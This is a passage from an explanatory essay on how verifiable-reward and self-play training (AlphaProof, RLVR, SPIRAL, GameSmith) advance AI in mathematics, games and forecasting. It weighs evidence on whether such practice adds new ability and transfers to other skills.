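DeepMind then had to find problems. Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but mathematics has no single starting position from which a program can reach everything else. DeepMind therefore used a version of its language model Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. The model translated each one many times, which produced about 80 million statements.

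Many of the translations were wrong. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, the translator was correct 60% of the time. These errors did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still an exact statement that is either true or false. If the translator drops the word "positive" from a problem about positive integers and the resulting statement is false, AlphaProof can practise by disproving it. The training software randomly assigned AlphaProof to prove or disprove the statement on each attempt.

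AlphaProof then searched for a proof much as AlphaZero searches for a move. The network took the remaining goals as input, suggested tactics and estimated how many more steps the proof would take. Lean carried out each tactic and returned the new goals. Since there was no opponent, the search could keep extending one tree until it found a proof or ran out of time. When a tactic split a goal into several parts, AlphaProof had to prove all of them, so it concentrated on the part that looked hardest.

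Each tactic subtracted one point from the score, which favoured short proofs. Where a proof branched, only the longest branch counted. A proof that takes two tactics and then splits into branches of three and seven therefore scores −9 rather than −12. The network learned only from proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted. The software gave priority to problems that AlphaProof solved sometimes but not always, and allowed more search on problems that AlphaProof had recently failed to solve.

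For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trained again on the problem itself. Gemini wrote simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results, and other software made small systematic changes to the problem. Together they produced hundreds of thousands of variants. A copy of AlphaProof then practised on these variants and the original, like a student who gets stuck and works through easier versions first. This was expensive but effective, as the share of problems solved shows. (A TPU-day is one of Google's chips running for a day.)

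| Computing per problem | Past Olympiad problems, without geometry | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The Putnam is a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, and these problems were not in the training data.

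In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry program had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved three of the problems, including one that only five contestants solved.

AlphaProof and the contestants worked under different conditions. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each of AlphaProof's solutions took two or three days, while contestants get nine hours for all six problems. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

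AlphaProof's results also varied across areas of mathematics. With training on variants, it solved 75.7% of the past Olympiad problems in number theory but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics, which deals with counting and arrangements. The translator was also weakest at combinatorics, so poorer practice may be part of the reason, though Hubert and colleagues don't test this.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

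Developers of general language models use a simpler method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which does not need a search tree. The model writes several complete answers to a problem, and a program checks each one. The checker might compare the final number with a known solution, run the code on tests or pass a proof to Lean. Training then makes the successful answers more likely.

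Suppose the question is what remainder 7^100 leaves when divided by 5. The correct answer is 1, but the model gives it only a quarter of the time. It writes eight answers, and the checker gives each correct one a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. A common version of the method compares each reward with the average for the group:

A_i = (r_i − m) / s

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of the eight rewards. With two correct answers, m is 0.25 and s is 0.433, so a correct answer gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and a wrong one gets −0.58.

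| Answer | Probability before | Times written | A for each | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 25% | 2 | +1.73 | 39.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 4 | −0.58 | 38.4% |
| 4 | 25% | 2 | −0.58 | 22.2% |

To get the last column, we multiply each answer's old probability by e^(S / 8), where S is the sum of the values of A for that answer, and then rescale the three results to total 100%. For the correct answer, the multiplier is e^(2 × 1.73 / 8) = 1.54. Real training shifts probabilities in the same direction, but by much smaller amounts, and it acts on the words of each answer instead of on three ready-made options.

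If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025), which applies this method to Lean proofs, therefore used only training problems that the model had solved between 2 and 16 times in 32 attempts. A model that finds the right answer once in a thousand tries would fail all eight attempts 99.2% of the time. StarCraft II posed the same difficulty, since a beginner almost never wins.

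The checker can also reward bad reasoning. If a model makes two mistakes that cancel out, it still reaches the right number, and training reinforces both mistakes. Code can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) separates methods that reward only the final outcome from methods that reward individual steps. Lean can support either, since it checks every step.

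AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game, but a language model that practises remainder problems uses the same network to write letters and summarise contracts. Narrow training may therefore affect everything else the model does, and researchers can test whether it improves those other skills. AlphaProof falls between the two, because its own network writes only Lean tactics but it relied on Gemini, a general model, for its problems and candidate answers.

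### Whether the training adds ability

Since a model learns only from problems that it sometimes solves, the training might add no new ability and merely make the model more reliable at what it could already do. Yue and colleagues (2025) argued for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*

They relied on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

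pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Consider a test with two problems, and suppose that training raises a model's success rate on the first but makes it stop trying the approach that occasionally solved the second:

| | First problem | Second problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 2% | 21% | 99.7% |
| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

The trained model does more than twice as well as the untrained model when each gets one attempt, but with 256 attempts the untrained model solves nearly all the problems and the trained model solves half.

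Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in real models, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better than the original models with one attempt, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds. The trained models' solutions were mostly ones that the original models could already produce. But training on a stronger model's answers did let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

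If this held in general, it would be a serious problem for claim (a) outside games. A language model is first trained on human text, so practice could bring out what the model had absorbed from people but couldn't take it much further. AlphaZero didn't have this limit because it used no human games.

One reply is that a correct final answer doesn't show that the model could solve the problem, since some of its hundreds of attempts will reach the right number by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2025) counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also sound, and the trained models then kept an advantage over the base models even with many attempts per problem. However, the reasoning was judged by another language model, which can make mistakes. Lucky guesses also can't explain the programming results, since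 code hardly ever passes a good set of tests by accident.

Another reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks, their model succeeded where the original failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest, and some mathematics tests showed little or no gain when the models had many attempts at each problem.

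AlphaProof's results also count against the idea that practice only improves reliability. Hubert and colleagues report that the final network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 search simulations, and that earlier versions couldn't reach this level even with far more search. AlphaProof's training may be better suited to making new discoveries, since the search explores beyond the network's first choices and the problems change as the network improves.

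Yue and colleagues probably described the training of early 2025 correctly, but their result doesn't establish a limit on the method. The result also matters less when a checker is available. A developer using Lean can submit all 256 attempts and keep one that passes, so even a 2% success rate is useful. A doctor has no such checker for 256 suggested diagnoses, and would much prefer the model that is right more often on its first attempt.

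### Contests and benchmarks

General language models caught up with AlphaProof within a year. At the 2025 Olympiad, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without Lean. Five human contestants got full marks, so the models' performance was not yet superhuman. Alexander Wei, who worked on OpenAI's model, said that long written proofs are hard to check and that progress on them had required going beyond rewards that can be clearly verified.

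The programming results were stronger. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, which university teams spend years preparing for, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems in the five hours allowed. The best human team solved 11, and Google DeepMind's system solved 10. However, contest problems come with exact specifications, unlike most commercial programming work.

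Programs that write Lean proofs also improved. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, while AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. Another such system, Harmonic's Aristotle, reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 Olympiad.

Contest problems are meant to take hours. Epoch AI, a research institute, asked mathematicians for harder ones for its FrontierMath test, whose problems have definite answers that a program can check. Tier 4, the hardest set, contains research-level problems. When it opened in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% by September 2026. The article adds that Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved,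 and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections can't account for most of the rise from 5% to 97.6%. But the errors suggest that even professional problem writers find it hard to supply correct answers in bulk.

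Every problem on FrontierMath's original tiers has a known answer, so people can solve it. Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős results cover problems without that guarantee, taken from the hundreds of open questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Most of the open problems in Epoch's set stayed unsolved, so a nearly perfect score on problems with known answers doesn't carry over to open ones. The results don't show how far the models fall short of the best people, though, because people haven't solved those problems either.

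### Claims to have solved open problems

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the motion of a smooth fluid can break down in a finite time, with the speed growing without limit. The question is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, about 10,000 copies of an internal model found the proof together in 88 hours, and translating it into Lean took another 17.

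The proof allows a smooth outside force to push the fluid. Clay's official wording permits this, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that most people who speak of the Navier–Stokes problem mean the version without a force. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize. Clay said three days later that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would not rush its review.

Mathematicians quoted in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believe the proof is correct, but find its 166 pages very hard to read. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the Lean code with the paper and found that they don't match, so the code can't guarantee the paper's argument. In Lemma 8.6, for example, the paper claims a stronger estimate than the one the code proves.

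This mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the solution. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But the mismatch contradicts the claim in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) that Lean's check completely eliminates specious reasoning. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement in the file. People still have to confirm that this statement is the intended theorem and that the accompanying paper makes the same argument.

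More claims followed in the autumn, and by early December outsiders had checked them to very different degrees:

| Claim in 2026 | What outsiders had checked | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Forced Navier–Stokes, OpenAI, 8 September | Mathematicians thought it correct, and a Cambridge team compared parts of the code and the paper | A formal proof that matches the paper, and Clay's verdict |
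| 722 manuscripts, OpenAI, 6 October | No review of the whole collection had appeared | Lean proofs for many of the results |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, OpenAI, 26 October | Five physicists confirmed that the Lean statement fits the problem | The 1,147-page written proof |
| Riemann hypothesis, Levent Alpöge with Claude, 20 November | Lean's developers certified both the statement and the proof | A full written account that people can follow |
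| Unforced Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, 20 November | Nobody outside the team had checked it | A file of numerical data that a key step needs |

The 722 manuscripts came from the same unreleased model as the forced Navier–Stokes proof. Genewein and colleagues mention such a batch, with many of the results formalised in Lean, as an example of what current systems can do at high cost. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, so the number of new theorems may be lower than 722.

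OpenAI's proof concerns Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces. It settles only half of Clay's problem, and the other half, known as the mass gap, is still open. OpenAI chose the committee that approved the proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee said it did not claim to fully understand the proof.

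The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, has had the most convincing check. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released about 17 million lines of Lean. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in his files matched the standard Lean statement of the hypothesis, and separate proof checkers then accepted the proof. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its library, certified the result the next day. Their certificate covers the classical hypothesis but not the more general version that Alpöge also claims. The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize.

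These results are strong evidence that a checker can take AI beyond human level in at least parts of mathematics. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published how much of their models' skill came from practice with verifiable rewards. The checker also helped during the search by rejecting bad attempts, and people contributed too. Mathematicians were already close to the Navier–Stokes result, and Alpöge chose the overall approach to the Riemann hypothesis before Claude, in his words, "far outpaced me".

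### Where the questions come from

Lean can confirm that a theorem is true but cannot measure whether it was worth proving. A computer can endlessly produce statements like 3,817 + 2,946 = 6,763 and check each one, but a program that practised on them would become very good at addition and learn little else. AlphaProof avoided this by starting from a million problems that people had written because they found them instructive. Even the variants that Gemini generated automatically were based on a target problem that someone had chosen, and Gemini learned to write them from 791 examples.

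New concepts are harder still, because nobody can prove a definition right or wrong. Hubert and colleagues point out that competition problems use a fixed set of ideas, while research mathematics keeps adding new ones. Lean will accept both a definition of prime numbers and a definition of numbers whose digits add up to 11, but its check doesn't show that primes lead to two thousand years of mathematics and the other numbers to almost none. Hubert and colleagues call mathematical taste an open research question.

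Mathematicians also want more from a proof than correctness. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* says that proofs should bring understanding as well as certainty. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) observes that proofs used to bring both together, because nobody could check a proof without following it. Developers can now automatically reward a model for correct proofs, but no program can score nearly as well whether a proof brings understanding, so training puts much less pressure on a model to explain itself.

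These limits constrain claim (a) less than they may seem to. Mathematicians have already written down thousands of open questions they want answered, and a system that only answered other people's questions could still surpass every mathematician at proving theorems. The limits matter more for claim (c). Mathematics was unusually well suited to this kind of training because it had an exact language, a reliable checker and centuries of recorded problems. A developer who wanted to do the same for management or diplomacy would have to start without any of the three.

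## Experiments on whether game training improves other skills

To test claim (b), that skill gained through practice doesn't carry over to other skills, researchers can train a language model on games, without any mathematics, and then test it on mathematics. Several groups have done this since 2025, and the models usually scored higher after the training, though the reason is much less clear.

### SPIRAL

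Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model from Alibaba. A base model has learned to predict text but hasn't yet had the further training that turns it into a chatbot. It practised three games:

- tic-tac-toe
- Kuhn poker, a tiny form of poker with only a jack, a queen and a king
- Simple Negotiation, in which two players trade goods such as wood and gold that each of them values differently.

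One model played both sides. On each turn it wrote out its reasoning and then a move, and at the end the software gave the winner +1 and the loser −1, or both 0 for a draw. Training compared each result with a running average for that game and that side:

b ← 0.95·b + 0.05·R

A = R − b

Here R is the result, b is the running average, and A sets how strongly training reinforces what the player wrote. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe averages +0.4 and the second −0.4. A is then 0.6 when the first player wins and 1.4 when the second player wins, so the model gets little credit for the advantage of moving first.

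Training took about 25 hours on eight processors. Liu and colleagues then gave the model six mathematics tests and two tests of wider knowledge. For comparison, they trained another copy to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Test | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.4% | 74.2% | 78.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.6% | 13.7% | 19.7% |
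| AIME 2025 | 6.2% | 11.7% | 13.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 33.3% | 37.6% | 41.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 42.4% | 51.1% | 61.6% |
| Minerva Math | 29.4% | 40.1% | 42.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30.6% | 37.8% | 40.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 47.2% | 51.3% | 58.5% |
| Average | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |

Training against an opponent that made random moves failed. Training against a fixed Gemini model helped less than self-play because the learner stopped improving once it had found ways to exploit that model.

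The gain depended heavily on the starting model. Two other base models improved by 10.1 and 8.0 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, gained 2.0 points, and a model DeepSeek had already trained to reason gained 1.4.

Liu and colleagues think the games taught habits of reasoning that also work in mathematics. They used GPT-4.1 to look for three of these habits in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, while expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions. This shows that the model used similar reasoning in both places, but not that it learned the reasoning from games, because Qwen had presumably been trained on thousands of proofs by cases before the game training began.

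### STRATAGEM

A player can win a hand of poker by working out the odds or by remembering that a king beats a queen, and SPIRAL rewards both equally. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *STRATAGEM* that ordinary self-play therefore teaches many rules of thumb that are useless outside the game. They kept SPIRAL's three games and base model, but had GPT-4 score the reasoning in a sample of the matches.

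One score, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning could apply elsewhere. GPT-4 checks for abstract concepts, a clear structure and general principles. Its instructions suggest replacing the game's terms with variables, such as "Option A" for "King", and asking whether the logic still holds. The other score, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts to the opponent and builds on earlier conclusions. Training then uses

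A′ = A·φ + 0.2·ψ

Suppose two players each win with A = 1. One relies on a rule of thumb and gets φ = 0.175 and ψ = 0, so A′ = 0.175. The other lists the cases and builds on them, getting φ = 0.85 and ψ = 0.75, so A′ = 1.

Before ψ adds anything back, the formula penalizes careful analysis more than a rule of thumb when the model loses. With A = −1, the same φ scores give −0.85 for the careful analysis and −0.175 for the rule of thumb. φ therefore makes the model learn more from games that contain abstract reasoning, whether it won or lost them.

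Feng and colleagues report that STRATAGEM scored higher than SPIRAL on eight of nine tests, including 76.0% against 71.0% on MATH-500 and 60.0% against 45.0% on AMC 2023. But they got the SPIRAL scores by rerunning its published code. The scores in the original SPIRAL paper are higher than STRATAGEM's on six of the eight tests that both papers use, and equal on a seventh.

The two papers report opposite results for SPIRAL on AMC 2023. Liu and colleagues found a gain of 19.2 points, while the rerun ended 5 points below its starting score. Some of this difference is chance, because the tests are short. For example, STRATAGEM scored 20% on AIME 2024 and the rerun scored 10%, a difference of only three problems out of 30.

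Five human judges, who didn't know which model had written what, also found STRATAGEM's reasoning in games more abstract than SPIRAL's. This confirms that the training produced the kind of reasoning GPT-4 rewarded, but the judges assessed games, not mathematics. The training also no longer relies on game results alone. GPT-4 encodes a great deal about what mathematical reasoning looks like, and some of the improvement may come from its preferences.

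### GameSmith

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, asked whether more games would produce more transfer. They used GPT-5 to invent and code new games. Each game had to fit one of three templates, which were based on SPIRAL's games and had fixed scoring code. In one of the new games, Target Sum, the winning hand is the one that adds up closest to a target without going over.

Automatic tests then replayed each game many times to check that

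- every game ended, with one side's gain equal to the other's loss
- players couldn't see hidden information
- a simple program could play it properly
- it wasn't a copy of a game already accepted.

A different language model also wrote its own version of each game from the same rules, and both versions had to give the same results. The final collection included 26 of the 80 proposed games. Adding SPIRAL's three games and making many changes to rules, board size and notation produced 336 variants.

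To check the tests, Li and colleagues planted 30 bugs in the three original games, and the tests caught all of them. When a bug swapped the winner and the loser throughout a game, which could have trained a model to lose, only the comparison with the independently written version revealed it.

The model first learned to imitate Qwen3-32B playing these games against itself, and then practised by self-play. Li and colleagues measured its average score on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning:

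| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Imitation on SPIRAL's three games | 60.6% |
| Imitation on ordinary reasoning problems | 60.8% |
| Imitation on GameSmith's games | 62.5% |
| Imitation on GameSmith's games, then self-play | 64.9% |

With the amount of training held constant, using more families of games raised the average score from 59.1% with 4 families to 63.5% with 23, and the largest gain came between 4 and 8. With all 29 families, adding more examples of the same games raised the score from 57.0% to 62.3% over roughly the first 1,000 recorded games, after which it stayed flat. Adding new kinds of games was therefore more useful than adding examples, although a computer can generate both without limit.

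The table also suggests that games aren't essential. Training on ordinary reasoning problems, solved by the same teacher model, worked almost as well as training on the new games. On Mistral-Nemo, one of the other three models tested, it worked better by 5.8 points. Of the 19.4 points gained, 17.0 came from imitating a stronger model, which had learned to reason long before it played these games. Self-play added the remaining 2.4 points, and between 0.3 and 2.8 points on the other models.

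### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Transfer also depends on the training method. Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 openly available models that had received extra training in reasoning. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics improved little in other areas. The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone in two ways. With reinforcement learning, the gains carried over well to other tasks, while training the model to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at general tasks.

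This is probably because reinforcement learning raises the probability of some of the model's own answers, whereas imitation trains it to produce text it would not have written. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's internal representations and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did.

Training models to imitate games had mixed effects on their other skills. When Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek's reasoning model this way, its average score fell from 60.4% to 58.3%, while self-play raised it to 61.8%. In Li and colleagues' experiments, imitation cut Mistral-Nemo's score on graduate-level science from 32.2% to 20.1%. But it greatly improved the Qwen base models, which had much more to gain from seeing worked reasoning and no earlier chatbot training to lose. The effect of imitation therefore probably depends on what the model has already learned.

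### How far to trust the gains

The same model's starting scores vary widely between papers. The table below adds *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which used mathematics instead of games. In its method, one copy of a model writes problems and another copy solves them.

| Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500 | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, self-play on games | 73.4% | 78.2% | 4.8 |
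| Feng and colleagues, self-play on games | 65.8% | 76.0% | 10.2 |
| Li and colleagues, imitation of games | 63.2% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, self-written problems | 61.4% | 82.2% | 20.8 |

The starting scores differ by 12 points, more than twice SPIRAL's gain on this test. The final scores are closer, so much of the difference between the reported gains comes from how well each group got the untrained model to answer. A base model may solve a problem but get no credit because it keeps writing until it reaches the length limit or doesn't put its answer where the marking software looks for it.

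Before the main training, Zhang and colleagues briefly taught the model to write out its reasoning and answer in the required format. This step alone raised its average over six mathematics tests from 35.3% to 41.5%, and its AIME 2024 score from 6.1% to 13.3%. The training examples also contained reasoning, so they may have taught the model more than the format. The same step lowered the averages of all five smaller models.

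SPIRAL's results on games outside its training also point to formatting as an explanation for its gains. In a dice game called Pig, the base model won 0.2% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the SPIRAL model won 99.8%. But an ordinary instruction-tuned model won 97.6%. At tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, the base model did worse than a player choosing legal moves at random. It probably lost more from failing to make valid moves than from lacking strategy.

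Another concern is that Qwen3 may have seen some of the test questions and their answers in training, since most of the questions were already on the internet. Game training can't teach the model these answers, but it might make the model better at recalling them. Li and colleagues removed 111 of the 26,904 problems in their comparison data for overlapping with the tests, but they couldn't do the same for the text Alibaba used to train Qwen3.

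The training tasks may also be closer to the tests than they look. Li and colleagues write that their games contain no mathematics, but they later attribute the extra gain in mathematics to the arithmetic in many of the new games, such as adding up cards or finding remainders. Some of their other tests involve working out where objects end up after a series of swaps, which is similar to following a trading game.

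All the game experiments used small models, with at most about 12 billion parameters. Even after SPIRAL's training, Qwen3-4B solved only a fifth of the problems on AIME 2024, a math contest for American high-school students. Models that already had more training gained less, which suggests that a leading model might gain very little, but these papers didn't test one.

### New skill, existing knowledge or tidier answers

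A model can score higher after game training because it has learned a new skill, makes better use of what it already knew, or writes longer or tidier answers.

The evidence that game training teaches a new skill is weaker than the papers suggest. In SPIRAL, training on Kuhn poker alone raised the model's average score from 34.0% to 43.4%, nearly as much as training on all three games together. A game with three cards seems unlikely to teach that much mathematics. It teaches no chemistry or biology, yet the model also improved on graduate-level science questions. The model must have learned the facts it needed in earlier training, so the games at most helped it reason with them.

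These results fit well with the idea that game training helps a model make better use of what it already knows. That would also explain why the benefit levels off after a modest amount of practice, since the model has only so much knowledge to draw on. Liu and colleagues saw their gains begin to plateau, as did Li and colleagues when they added more recorded games.

Whether the model writes out its reasoning also matters. Without the separate averages for each side, SPIRAL's model gradually stopped writing down its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. When Li and colleagues kept only the moves in their training examples, the model's average fell to 28.8%, below the untrained model's 45.5%. These results show that a model does badly if it learns to skip its reasoning, but not that longer reasoning accounts for the whole gain from game training. DeepSeek's model already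 reasoned at length and still gained 1.4 points from self-play, though a gain that small could have other causes.

One experiment could separate the three explanations. Researchers would invent a game that depends on a particular mathematical idea, and choose an idea that the model can't yet use. They would then train three copies of the model:

- one on the real game
- one on the same game with a coin toss deciding who gets the reward
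- one only on writing out its reasoning and giving its answer in the required format.

All three models would get the same amount of training and the same limit on answer length. The researchers would repeat each run several times and test the models on newly written problems, half of which need the idea from the game. They would also give the original model 1,000 attempts at each problem, a more extreme version of the test used in the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new ability.

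| Main cause of the gain | Copy trained only on format | Original model with 1,000 attempts | Problems that improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| New skill | Falls short of the game-trained copy | Still fails problems that the game-trained copy solves | Mostly those that need the idea |
| Better use of existing knowledge | Falls short of the game-trained copy | Solves nearly all the same problems | Both kinds |
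| Longer or tidier answers | Does as well as the game-trained copy | Solves nearly all the same problems | Both kinds |

The copy trained on coin tosses would show whether winning matters at all. If it improved as much as the copy trained on real results, practice at writing about a game would be enough to produce the improvement, without any skill at playing it. SPIRAL's failed run against random opponents is some evidence that the quality of the game matters, but the players in that run were still competing under the real rules.

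### Models that start with language

AlphaZero's separate networks started from random weights, so they had no earlier knowledge to draw on. A network with Qwen's design, trained from random weights on SPIRAL's three games, might learn to play them perfectly, but it would score close to zero on MATH-500 because it couldn't read the questions.

Qwen had learned English, arithmetic and a good deal of science before it played any games. Because it uses one network for everything, a habit that poker strengthens can also appear when it writes a proof. Claim (b) therefore fairly describes programs that learn one game from scratch, but it is too strong for pretrained language models. Practice at games can improve their other skills, even if the improvement mostly draws on what they already knew.

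None of these experiments tested whether superhuman skill at a game improves other skills. Perfect play in tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker is already known, so no program can be better at them than a well-prepared person. A closer test would train a pretrained language model until it beat every professional at Go, then compare its mathematics, writing and planning with those of a copy that had no Go training. That much practice at one game might improve the model's reasoning further or damage skills that the game doesn't use.

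## Forecasting and persuasion, where practice cannot be simulated

Forecasting and persuasion test claim (c), that AI systems' ability stays bounded without unlimited scored practice, because a forecaster can't rerun an election and a persuader can't take back a sentence and try another.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, predict in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans ...". They make the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes the passage.

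They think both tasks have a high "irreducible error", because events and people are partly random, and that trained humans are already close to the limit. On this view, more practice wouldn't take AI much further. But they also hold something like (c). In 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, which now shares the essay's name, that tasks with large gains from self-play should be "the exception rather than the rule".

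One argument predicts that AI will not clearly surpass the best people at forecasting and persuasion, while the other predicts that a shortage of practice will keep it below human level. If AI matches the best people, that would count against the second argument but not the first. Only a clear AI lead would count against both.

### Why forecasting practice is scarce

A program can play a game of Go in seconds, but a question about next year's election provides only one result, after the election. Old questions can be scored immediately, but a language model's training text often contains the answers. Asking a model trained on text up to 2026 who would win the 2024 American election tests its memory. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that several papers claiming models had beaten top forecasters used questions that had already resolved. *ForecastBench*, a running comparison of models and people,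 avoids this problem by asking only about future events.

Developers can still practise on past events if they keep later information from the model. They take a model whose training text ends in, say, June 2025, let it search only documents from before July, and ask it about events that autumn. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that startups do this with snapshots of old data. They can wipe the model's memory, change its instructions and rerun the same questions as often as they like, which no human forecaster can do.

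This is more practice than (c) assumes, but it is limited because the archive contains only events that happened, and many of them were correlated. A hundred questions about oil prices in one year may all depend on the same war, so a bot tuned on them may learn about that war but little about forecasting.

### The Brier score and irreducible error

Most comparisons use the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

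B = (1/N) · Σ (p_i − o_i)²

Here N is the number of questions, p_i is the probability the forecaster gave event i, and o_i is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives three events an 80% chance each, and two of them happen. The score is (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.64) / 3 = 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

The formula also makes "irreducible error" precise. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

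(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the forecaster's error, and the second remains however good the forecaster is. If q is 70%, a perfect forecaster still averages 0.21, while one who says 90% averages 0.25. In these terms, Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people have already made the first term small.

Nobody can observe q, so the size of the second term has to be judged. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that it is large for most things people want to predict, because sports, box-office takings and politics are unpredictable in much the same way as next month's weather. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that prediction markets beat a constant guess of 50% by only 0.04 on sports questions, while the paid Pro Forecasters at Metaculus, a forecasting website, beat it by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions. That would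 give the Pros a score of about 0.12, which is what a perfect forecaster would score if every outcome were 86% certain in advance. Real questions may be more or less certain than that, so the Pros' score doesn't show how much better a forecaster could do.

### ForecastBench

The usual human standard is the superforecaster, someone with a long record of unusual accuracy. A 2015 study cited by Hindustan Times found that, 300 days ahead, superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

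ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses two kinds of question. Software generates dataset questions from records such as share prices and economic statistics. Market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. Epoch AI explains that results are reported on a scale from 0 to 100, where an uninformed guess scores 50. The formula is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier score, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions.

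Models have improved quickly on this test. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier update, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. In April 2026, the best AI still had about 50% more error than superforecasters on market questions, 0.059 against 0.039, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). By July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from three developers were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters:

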